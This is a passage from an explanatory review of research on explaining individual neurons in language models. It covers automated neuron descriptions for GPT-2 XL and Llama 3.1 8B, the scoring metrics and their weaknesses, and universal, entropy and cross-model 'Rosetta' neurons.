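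They chose the groups of neurons in three ways: by how highly GPT-4's explanations scored for the concept, at random, and by how strongly the neurons responded to the concept's words compared with other words in the test. On most tasks, using the explanations to decide which neurons to edit worked about as well as choosing at random. The exception was numbers, where the explanations beat random choice but still did far worse than choosing by the neurons' activations.

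A label like "years" can fail this test even if it is correct. The neuron may respond just as strongly to 2000 as to 2023, and swapping two equal activations changes nothing. Its activation could still give later layers the information that the word is a year, but not which year. Bills and colleagues had only tried to describe what activates each neuron, and OpenAI listed the lack of information about neurons' effects among the method's limitations.

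But the third way of choosing neurons shows that the tasks were possible. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that responded most selectively to a concept had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The relevant neurons existed, but the explanations did a poor job of identifying them. That 20% is also nearly 1,300 neurons, far more than one per concept.

### The same unit, a different meaning

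GPT-4 read excerpts from a single collection of text. Two years earlier, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had shown how much the choice of collection can matter.

Researchers gave BERT sentences from four sources and, for each unit, looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most. Among questions from the website Quora, unit 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Its top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with dates. Its top sentences from novels described someone taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Any one of these three lists, seen alone, would have supported a confident explanation of the unit.

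Two annotators reviewed each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top ten or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the pattern usually depended on the source, and a unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues identified three causes:

- **Narrow sources.** A simple classifier could tell from BERT's vectors which source a sentence came from. Each source occupies its own region of the space of possible vectors, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from source to source.
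- **Clustering.** BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences at the edge of a region therefore tend to resemble one another, even if the direction itself has no meaning.
- **Overeager annotators.** Some people found patterns in little more than half of the sets, while one found more patterns than there were sets.

A few odd sentences also turned up repeatedly. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. Leaving them out did not remove the illusion.

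The results don't transfer directly to GPT-2 XL. The "neurons" in this study are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence. They are not MLP neurons, and no nonlinearity makes their axes special. Random directions produced patterns as often as the coordinates did, in 82% of sets, as one would expect if the axes weren't special. MLP neurons are more likely to have a stable meaning. GPT-2's training data is also much more varied than a collection of Quora questions.

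Even in BERT, some directions had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation rose. This happened in all four sources for 1.9% of unit-word pairs, far more than chance would produce, since a steady trend in a single source would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one specific next token may not be subject to the illusion, because their role stays the same in every context. The paper took its examples from the Pile, a training set made up of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper did not test the neurons below their highest activations, where a second meaning would be most likely to appear.

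### Explainer, language or neuron

An explanation may score low because GPT-4 missed a pattern that a better explainer would find, because a short English phrase can't express the pattern, or because the neuron has no single pattern to find. There is evidence for all three causes, though not equally strong evidence for each.

GPT-4 missed some patterns. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that GPT-4 explained as "days of the week". The neuron also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it failed to fire on days that didn't come after "on". An explanation that mentioned "on" would have been much more accurate. Another neuron, which GPT-4 explained as responding to small or minor changes, responded about equally to big or major ones. Of 100 explanations that missed some of a neuron's firing, at least six had overlooked an opposite in this way.

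Checking would catch mistakes like these. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, saw how the neuron responded to them and revised its explanation. Human explanations also scored higher than GPT-4's. But according to Pichat and colleagues, the human scores were low as well, so bringing GPT-4 up to human level would still have left most neurons poorly explained.

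Lee and colleagues tried to improve the explanations by changing the prompt. Their simplest version showed the excerpts as ordinary text, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, and was less than half as long as OpenAI's prompt in tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the choice of prompt made no significant difference, and all five prompts scored between 0.119 and 0.124. Explainers trained specifically for the task later did better than GPT-4 on Llama 3.1 8B, so GPT-4's explanations were not the best achievable.

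The simulator may also cause some of the low scores, because a good explanation scores badly if the simulator misapplies it. Bills and colleagues found that larger simulators did better, but not as well as people. Five members of Lee and colleagues' team rated GPT-4's explanations of relatively well-explained neurons, and those written with OpenAI's prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5. In the simulation test, with GPT-3.5 as the simulator, explanations of neurons chosen in the same way scored only 0.23. Some of that gap must come from the weak simulator. But the raters were judging whether an explanation fitted the activations on their screen, which is easier than predicting new ones, so their ratings may be too generous.

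Natural-language explanations can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings or all Italian food. The explanation "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might work better. OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons represent concepts people have no word for.

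Vagueness probably isn't the main reason for the poor audit results, because Huang and colleagues had removed the ambiguous sentences. Explanations about the form of words, such as their spelling, leave less room for interpretation, and they had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. Clearer wording may account for some of that difference, but the clearer explanations still failed more than a fifth of the time.

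Huang and colleagues found that when a neuron fired on text its explanation did not cover, the extra triggers were in most cases unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own. This is how a polysemantic neuron would behave. A longer explanation could list every group, but a reader could not tell from the neuron's activation alone which group was present.

Other neurons can help resolve that ambiguity. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each explanation's concept from the activations of neurons in the same layer. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the neuron that GPT-4 had matched to the concept and 0.29 for a random one. With 16 neurons, F1 was 0.73 for those with the most similar explanations and 0.69 for random ones. Much of the information about a concept was therefore available from almost any 16 neurons in the layer, regardless of their explanations.

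OpenAI found that explanation scores improved when it trained models with different activation functions, the nonlinearities that produce a neuron's output. The explanations were still in English, so this is further evidence that at least part of the difficulty lay in how the original networks used their neurons.

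## Explanations of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

In 2023, people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, so a stronger explainer might have raised the low scores. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model specifically to explain neurons and ran it on all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. They worked at Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI systems.

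Llama's neurons are gated, so each can have large activations of either sign. Choi and colleagues collected separate examples for the two signs and explained each sign separately. One neuron's activations were most positive on text containing phrases such as "east coast" and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as a mention of Puget Sound. An explanation based only on the positive examples would have missed the Pacific Northwest text. Other neurons also often had strong positive and negative activations on related kinds of text.

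### Writing 25 explanations and keeping one

The text came from a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web pages, in excerpts of up to 95 tokens. Choi and colleagues divided it into three parts, one for writing explanations, one for choosing between them and one for final tests. For each neuron, they gave the explainer 10 to 20 of the excerpts with the strongest activations and put brackets around the most active tokens. The explainer then wrote several candidate explanations, each from a slightly different prompt.

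Candidate explanations of the same neuron varied widely in quality, so an explainer with only one attempt could easily have produced a bad one. Of five candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31, one about stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

To choose the best candidate explanation, Choi and colleagues had to score all of them, and prompting a large model to simulate the activations, as Bills and colleagues had done, was too slow and expensive. They instead trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to read an explanation and an excerpt and predict each token's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. They had no accurate explanations to train it on yet, so they trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidates for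 2,000 new neurons, and trained the final simulator on those.

They then made the explainer cheaper through distillation, which trains a model to produce directly what a slower procedure would have produced. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 50 candidate explanations for each of 2,000 neurons, and the researchers trained it on the best ones. Without this training, it would have needed about 150 candidates to match what the trained version achieved with 50. The trained version wrote 25 candidates for each sign of every neuron in Llama. The database cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

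### What the score of 0.61 measures

To compare the machine-written explanations with human ones, Choi and colleagues asked four experts to describe some neurons. The expert with the best scores, a member of the research team, then explained either the positive or the negative activations of each of 100 randomly chosen neurons. This person worked from the same excerpts as the explainer, could see the simulator's score, and tried about three explanations per neuron. The machine-written explanations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the human ones, and scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Some of that lead may come from the explainer having 25 attempts per neuron instead of about three.

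The score is again a correlation between real and predicted activations, here pooled over all tokens in 25 excerpts that were not used to write or choose the explanation. Twenty of these are the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and the other five are random. A score of 0.61 therefore measures how well a specially trained simulator predicts a neuron's activations on text chosen mostly for activating it strongly, rather than on ordinary text.

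Scores depended more on the simulator than on whether a human or a machine wrote the explanations. When Choi and colleagues rescored the same explanations with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a larger model without the special training, the average scores fell to 0.38 for the machine's and 0.34 for the human's. The trained simulator may be better at the task, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have learned links between an explanation's wording and a neuron's activity that no human reader would make. In that case, an explanation could score well without helping a person.

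This is one reason not to compare 0.61 with the average of 0.15 from 2023. The two projects also used different language models, texts and mixes of excerpts, and 0.61 is for the best of 25 attempts to explain one sign of a neuron's activations. Choi and colleagues tried the 2023 prompt format, which scored lower than their own but higher than the 2023 average, so a better prompt can't account for the whole difference.

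The comparison with human explainers is better evidence about whether weak explainers caused the low scores. On Llama, a small model explained neurons at least as well as a careful person did, and the two tended to score badly on the same neurons. It therefore isn't clear that a better explainer would have helped with those neurons, unless it could see patterns that both had missed. Scores in several layers fell into two groups, one high and one low, which suggests that some neurons are much harder to describe than others.

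### Testing the scores themselves

A higher score is only useful if bad explanations can't get it too. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this by damaging correct explanations. They treated an explanation as a set of labels marking the inputs it applies to. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of the labels at random, imitating an overly narrow explanation. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding wrong ones, imitating an overly broad explanation. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in experiments on real networks and in calculations for ideal neurons.

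A hypothetical example shows why many measures fail. Suppose one neuron fires on 100 out of 10,000 texts, and its explanation labels those 100 but also wrongly labels 100 others. Another neuron fires on only 10 texts, and its explanation labels those 10 but also wrongly labels 10 others. A perfect explanation would score 1 on every measure in the table.

| Measure | Neuron that fires on 100 texts | Neuron that fires on 10 texts |
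|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy, the share of texts on which the explanation matches the neuron's activity, hardly falls because the neuron is inactive on nearly all the texts and the explanation is correct on those. Recall doesn't fall at all because it doesn't count wrong labels. Most of the failures that Oikarinen and colleagues found came from measures that work poorly for rare concepts, which neurons often respond to.

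Correlation passed both tests, but it failed the extra labels test when calculated with equal parts top and random sampling, because the score fell for only 60% of real neurons. The researchers also tried the measures on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the output layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 means every correct explanation outscores every wrong one, ordinary correlation reached 0.88 and the top-and-random version reached 0.66.

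Choi and colleagues' sample is weighted even more towards strong activations. For the invented neuron that fires on 100 texts, five random texts would include none of the wrongly labelled ones about 95% of the time. Their score is somewhat stricter than this implies because it is calculated token by token. Even an excerpt that activates a neuron strongly has many tokens with little or no activation, and a vague explanation will lead the simulator to predict activity on some of them. But mistakes about text missing from the sample can't lower the score.

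Transluce built an interface that lets people search the explanations and change the neurons they find. In experiments with it, such mistakes appeared in "bible" neurons, which were active on text with no connection to the Bible. Choi and colleagues had taken their examples from the top of each neuron's activation range, but they note that the behaviour people want to understand sometimes depends on weaker activations.

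### Several explanations for one neuron

One short explanation of a "bible" neuron will be incomplete if the neuron also responds to something else. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron five explanations. Its method takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% with the highest average activation and sorts them into five groups by meaning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes an explanation for each group.

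OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but its five new explanations included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and words such as "a" and "an". If a neuron has a single meaning, its five explanations should resemble each other. For another neuron, nearly all five mentioned units of time.

However, a neuron with different explanations doesn't necessarily have different triggers. The method groups excerpts by what the whole text is about, so a neuron that responds only to the word "a" could end up with one group of recipes and another of memoirs.

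Kopf and colleagues scored an explanation by generating text to fit it and comparing how strongly the neuron activated on that text and on ordinary text. The figures below are the probability that a generated text activates the neuron more strongly than an ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Explanations scored | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the neuron's five | 0.85 | 0.71 |
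| Average of the neuron's five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| One explanation from an earlier method | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Best of five belonging to other neurons | 0.65 | – |

The earlier method for GPT-2 XL used a single explanation per neuron, written by GPT-4 in 2023. The best of the five new explanations scores 0.85, well above GPT-4's, but choosing the best of five raises any score. The best of five explanations borrowed from other neurons scores 0.65, about the same as GPT-4's explanation of the right neuron. The gap between 0.85 and 0.65 is evidence that the new explanations contain information about their neurons. But individually they were no better than GPT-4's, and on Llama they were barely better than guessing.

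This kind of score also fails the missing labels test. For the invented neuron that fires on 100 out of 10,000 texts, an explanation covering only 50 of them would still score above 0.99. The score is therefore a poor way to test whether five explanations cover everything a neuron does, which was the reason for writing five. Kopf and colleagues' second measure, the difference in average activation between the two kinds of text, fails the same test.

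*NeuronScope* (2026) uses a group of AI agents for the same task. They break broad explanations into simple parts, group the parts by meaning, and repeatedly revise each explanation after checking how the neuron responds. Atkinson and Feucht describe an earlier explainer, MAIA, that goes further by designing its own experiments. It proposes inputs, looks at the activations, and uses them to plan new inputs. An explainer like this could have tested a sentence about 2001 without needing one to appear in a random excerpt.

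### The claim that most neurons have one main meaning

Re-examining GPT-2 XL with better tools is the most direct test of whether weak tools caused the low scores of 2023. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original project and later joined the interpretability company Goodfire, did this in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine 500 random neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

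The sample is large enough that chance could move the 70% by only about four percentage points. The difference in standards between the two figures is a bigger problem, and in *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz warns against comparing them directly to measure improvement. A neuron can have one main meaning and still be active in many cases that a short explanation of that meaning would not predict.

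Cammarata reported higher figures for Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata says about 90% of neuron "poles" have a single main job, though many also have minor related uses. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% are still unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a gated neuron with two unrelated meanings, one per sign, can count as two successes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) notes that Cammarata called this audit preliminary and had not yet published the technical paper behind it.

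The essay argues that many neurons look polysemantic only because researchers haven't found what their triggers have in common. One neuron in a language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on encoded web addresses. The addresses contained "pr" words once decoded, and the Bengali also fit the pattern once translated. In other cases, a neuron's meaning spreads during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

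That last example explains why the triggers share a neuron, but someone who knew only the label "iy" would still be surprised when the neuron fired on "do it yourself". Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubted that researchers who understood part of what a neuron does could guarantee that they understood all of it.

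Looking for a common thread makes it easy to choose an explanation that is too broad. The essay's best-known case is an image classifier neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata reinterprets it as a detector of pointed, V-like shapes, an explanation that covers both triggers but could also cover many things the neuron ignores. There is some evidence that it isn't too broad, since the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. For the language models, the equivalent evidence would be a count of how often each neuron's "main job" correctly predicts whether it fires on randomly chosen text, which the essay's percentages don't measure.

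### Describing a whole internal state at once

Even if every neuron had an accurate explanation, people would have a lot to read, because Llama computes 458,752 neuron activations for each token. Choi and colleagues found that even clear explanations needed sorting before people could use them. Their interface automatically grouped the neurons relevant to a question, but the groups were sometimes uninformative.

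Some researchers now train a model to describe a whole internal state in words instead of explaining each neuron separately. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. A user can ask what the activations represent instead of piecing it together from thousands of labels. The company's *Natural Language Autoencoders* turns the internal states of its model Claude into text, then tries to reconstruct the states from that text.

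Reconstruction checks the text much as simulation checks a neuron's explanation, and it has a similar weakness. Two networks trained together could rely on wording that helps with reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The text also doesn't identify which neurons produced the state, so it can't replace neuron-level explanations for someone who wants to know how the model computed that state.

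## Neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds

Each explanation in the previous two sections describes a neuron in one model. Training starts from random weights, which are set by a random seed, and a different seed gives a different network even if the design and training text stay the same. An explanation may therefore describe an accident of one training run. If a neuron with the same behaviour appears in every run, the cause is more probably something in the text or the network's design. Researchers can look for such neurons using only their activations, without writing any explanations.

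*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) searched for neurons that recur in models trained from different random seeds. Wes Gurnee had earlier led the work on "social security", a phrase with no neuron dedicated to it. The researchers expected recurring neurons, which they call universal, to tend to respond to a single thing. Because the models they compared had the same design and training data, they should have more neurons in common than models that differ in more than the seed.

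### Matching neurons across five models

Gurnee and colleagues ran five models with the GPT-2 Medium architecture, each with 98,304 neurons, on 100 million tokens. They correlated each neuron in one reference model with every neuron in the other four, which made nearly 10 billion pairs for each of the four models.

A high correlation is not enough by itself. With so many candidates, the best one may match fairly well by luck. Two models may also hold the same information in a layer but divide it among their neurons differently. To allow for both, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the layer's axes, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures. A rotated layer carries the same information, but its axes are no longer single neurons. The excess correlation of neuron i is

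excessᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ max ρ(i, j) − max ρ(i, r) ]

where M is the set of other models (four here), j runs over the neurons of model m, r runs over the axes of its rotated layers, and ρ is the correlation.

If a neuron's best match in another model has a correlation of 0.8, and its best match among the rotated axes (random mixtures of that model's neurons) has 0.2, the difference is 0.6. If the differences for three other models are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, the neuron's excess correlation is the average of the four, 0.525, which is above the 0.5 threshold for calling a neuron universal. A neuron that reaches 0.6 against real neurons but 0.45 against random mixtures has a difference of only 0.15. The other model contains much of the same information, but no single neuron there matches it much better than a random mixture does.

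In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the 0.5 threshold. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled reason for choosing 0.5.

The matches were consistent across seeds. On average, a neuron's correlation with its best match was only 0.049 higher in the most similar model than in the least similar one, and for universal neurons it was 0.105 higher. A neuron's closest counterpart also tended to be at a similar depth in the network.

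### What the universal neurons respond to

Universal neurons are inactive most of the time and occasionally activate strongly, as one would expect of a detector for something specific. The other neurons' inputs to the nonlinearity mostly follow a bell curve, as would a sum of many small unrelated signals. Universal neurons also have larger weights. Training penalised large weights in these models, so a neuron with large weights is probably useful.

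Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into families by inspecting many by hand and then writing several hundred automatic tests. Each test labels every token by whether it has some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activations the label explains. If the variance falls from 4 to 1 once the label is known, the label explains 75% of it.

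| Family | Responds to | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | one word or word fragment | first two layers |
| Previous token | the token just before, for example one with a comma | fifth to seventh layers |
| Position | how far into the text the token is | first three layers |
| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout |
| Semantic | a topic or setting, such as medical abstracts or places in Japan | – |

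Unigram neurons were the most common. Some respond to a letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Universal neurons of this kind exist for 18 of the 26 letters. Semantic neurons are probably undercounted, because an automatic test is much harder to write for a topic than for a digit.

Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model, including 105 that responded to the marker at the start of a text, but few duplicates had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that duplicates may share a frequent trigger but differ in rarer ones, or that several imperfect detectors together make a more reliable one. If duplicates differ in their rarer triggers, even some universal neurons are polysemantic, and a correlation dominated by the frequent trigger would not reveal this.

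### Similar families in OPT models

Voita and colleagues found several of the same neuron families in OPT, a series of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, though they did not compare models trained from different seeds. OPT's neurons use ReLU, so each is either exactly zero or active, which let the researchers count how often a neuron fires and identify what it fires on.

A neuron counted as a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on a few particular tokens and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens. In the largest model, no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together covered over 10,000.

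A detector that fires on "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", as a key–value memory would, but unexpectedly it also pushes the residual stream away from "weather". The output weights of more than 80% of token detectors point away from the token that triggers them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing the current word to make room for a prediction of the next one.

Other OPT neurons depend on position and hardly at all on the text. The researchers selected neurons whose position in the text strongly predicts whether they are active (a mutual information above 0.05). In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals along the text, each shifted relative to the next, so that together they cover every position. The larger models have no such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues used the same procedure to find the position neurons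 in GPT-2. Position neurons are hard to fit into the key–value account, because their keys match no pattern in the text and their values favour no meaningful set of words.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. All of these dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, apparently because it is the only one that normalises its vectors after each layer instead of before.

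### Promoting and suppressing classes of words

The unembedding matrix turns the model's final vector into a score, or logit, for every token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix gives an estimate of how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. In the later layers, almost all of GPT-2 Medium's universal neurons had a recognisable pattern of these effects. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small class of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a class of tokens, such as those with an opening bracket. Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary, for example by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

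Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. Gurnee and colleagues found this order in all five seeds, even though most individual neurons don't recur across seeds. They found nearly the same order in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Oddly, a neuron that suppresses years fires much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think such neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that averaging the effects of neurons that promote and suppress years gives a better estimate. They inferred these roles from weights and activations. A direct test would be to silence a year-suppressing neuron and check whether the model then makes years too likely.

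### Switching off an attention head

The researchers did intervene to test two other roles. An attention head has to distribute 100% of its attention, even when it has nothing useful to copy. Heads in GPT-2 often put nearly all of it on the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 Medium, a typical head copies 19.4 times less from that marker than from other tokens, so attending to the marker effectively switches the head off.

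A neuron can cause this if its output weights point in the direction that makes a head attend to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues scored every neuron for this and tested the highest-scoring neuron in one layer by deleting its contribution only from the input of a single head in the next layer. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the marker and made the head's output larger, as predicted. They give five more examples. This is clear evidence that these neurons affect the heads they were paired with, but the researchers picked the pairs for their high scores, so it doesn't establish how much of the model's attention such neurons control.

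### Making a prediction less certain

Neuron 945 in GPT-2 Medium's last layer had some of the largest weights in the model, but its estimated effect on the logits was more uniform across tokens than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction, so the neuron seemed to have little effect despite its large weights. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it acted through layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its spread just before the unembedding. A neuron that makes the vector larger also makes the divisor larger, which shrinks all the logits.

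They fixed the neuron's activation at various values and did the same to 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 945's activation greatly increased the divisor and the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, but hardly changed the rank of the correct token. They therefore called neuron 945 an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes predictions more certain. But in some cases raising neuron 945's activation lowered the entropy, and setting an activation by hand doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text.

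Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. In GPT-2 Small, the final vector has 768 dimensions, and the unembedding matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

An example with invented numbers shows why this changes the model's certainty. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the logits has length 3 and the part that doesn't has length 0. Normalisation divides the vector by its total length (up to a constant), so the part that affects the logits ends up with length 1. If an entropy neuron adds 4 in a direction that doesn't affect the logits, the total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the part that does affect them shrinks to 0.6. If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, their logits fall to 2.4 and 1.2. The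 probability of the leading token drops from 0.88 to 0.77, but it remains the more likely of the two.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, its prediction error. They then repeated the ablation with the divisor frozen at its original value, so that the neuron could act only directly on the logits:

share through normalisation = 1 − direct effect / total effect

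If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.020, but only by 0.004 with the divisor frozen, then 80% of the effect depends on the divisor. This share was about 80% for the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, and 30–40% for those in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, provide a separate check. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalisation step of GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one step at a time, and briefly trained the models to adapt. Entropy neurons were inactive in the resulting models, as the mechanism predicts. But the loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only about 0.03, so either the model doesn't need this way of adjusting its confidence or it learned another one during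 the extra training.

### When entropy neurons act

Stolfo and colleagues also studied natural activations by resetting neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer to its average activation whenever it was above that level. This made the model's predictions slightly better where it had been right and much worse where it had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", but the writer had misspelled "mesotherapy". The neuron was active there and reduced the model's loss from the mistake.

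Repetition is a common cause of overconfidence, because a model tends to predict that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before. The researchers repeated strings of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, held neuron 2378 at its level from the first. This lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%, so the artificial test exaggerates the neuron's usual influence. The researchers also traced the neuron's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Switching off three of them brought the neuron's activation during the repeat close to its level in the first copy. This account is much fuller than a label because it covers what activates the neuron, how it acts and when that helps.

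Entropy neurons may do more than scale the logits. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating them makes models switch between information in the prompt and knowledge from training more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons does. A neuron in the last layer that only scaled the logits would leave the top answer unchanged, so these neurons must also directly affect which token ranks first. Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, before and after post-training. The neurons could still activate at different strengths, which a comparison of weights would miss.

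Stolfo and colleagues found another group, token frequency neurons, that adjust confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. When a model has little information, a sensible fallback is to predict each token about as often as it occurs in general. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M moves the prediction towards this fallback by suppressing common words, apparently because the model on average predicts them more often than they occur. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons had a much larger influence on the distance from this fallback.

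### When universal neurons appear in training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used 5 million tokens to apply the excess-correlation test to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each threshold.

| Share of training completed | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
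| 50% | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 75% | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

More than four-fifths of the final number of recurring neurons were already present at the first measurement, so most emerged before the period studied. The headline percentage also depends on the threshold. In the table, moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction roughly doubles or halves the count.

Over 80% of neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in the fourth to sixth layers gained or lost universal status more often. This measures whether a neuron still has counterparts, which it could keep even if what activates it gradually changed.

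Nandan and colleagues then set neurons to zero. Zeroing the universal neurons substantially changed the model's predictions, especially when those neurons were in the first layer. Zeroing all the others, they report, changed very little. If so, GPT-2 Small predicts text almost as well without about 95% of its MLP neurons. That is hard to believe, especially since universal neurons are usually near zero anyway, so zeroing them should make no difference on most tokens. The result needs a replication that replaces activations with their averages. For now, the safer conclusion is that universal neurons in the first layer strongly affect the model's predictions.

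### Fewer in proportion, but more selective, in larger models

The share of universal neurons was three times as high in GPT-2 Small as in GPT-2 Medium, which suggested that recurrence might decline with model size. But Pythia-160M, which is about as small as GPT-2 Small, had the same low share as GPT-2 Medium, so Gurnee and colleagues left the question open.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for recurring neurons in models of up to about 30 billion parameters. Few groups can afford to train a model of that size from several seeds, so the researchers compared different model families instead (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5). Two neurons in different models match if each is the other's most correlated counterpart over about 10 million tokens. They call these Rosetta neurons. The rule sets no minimum correlation, so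 a Rosetta neuron may fall below the 0.5 threshold for universal neurons. As a check, they applied the rule to untrained networks and found very few matches.

The number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a 50-fold increase in total neurons, from 40,000 to 2 million, gives about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of the total falls to about a fifth of what it was.

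Dravid and colleagues explain this as competition between features for a limited number of neurons. They assume that training settles on the division that solves

maximise Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

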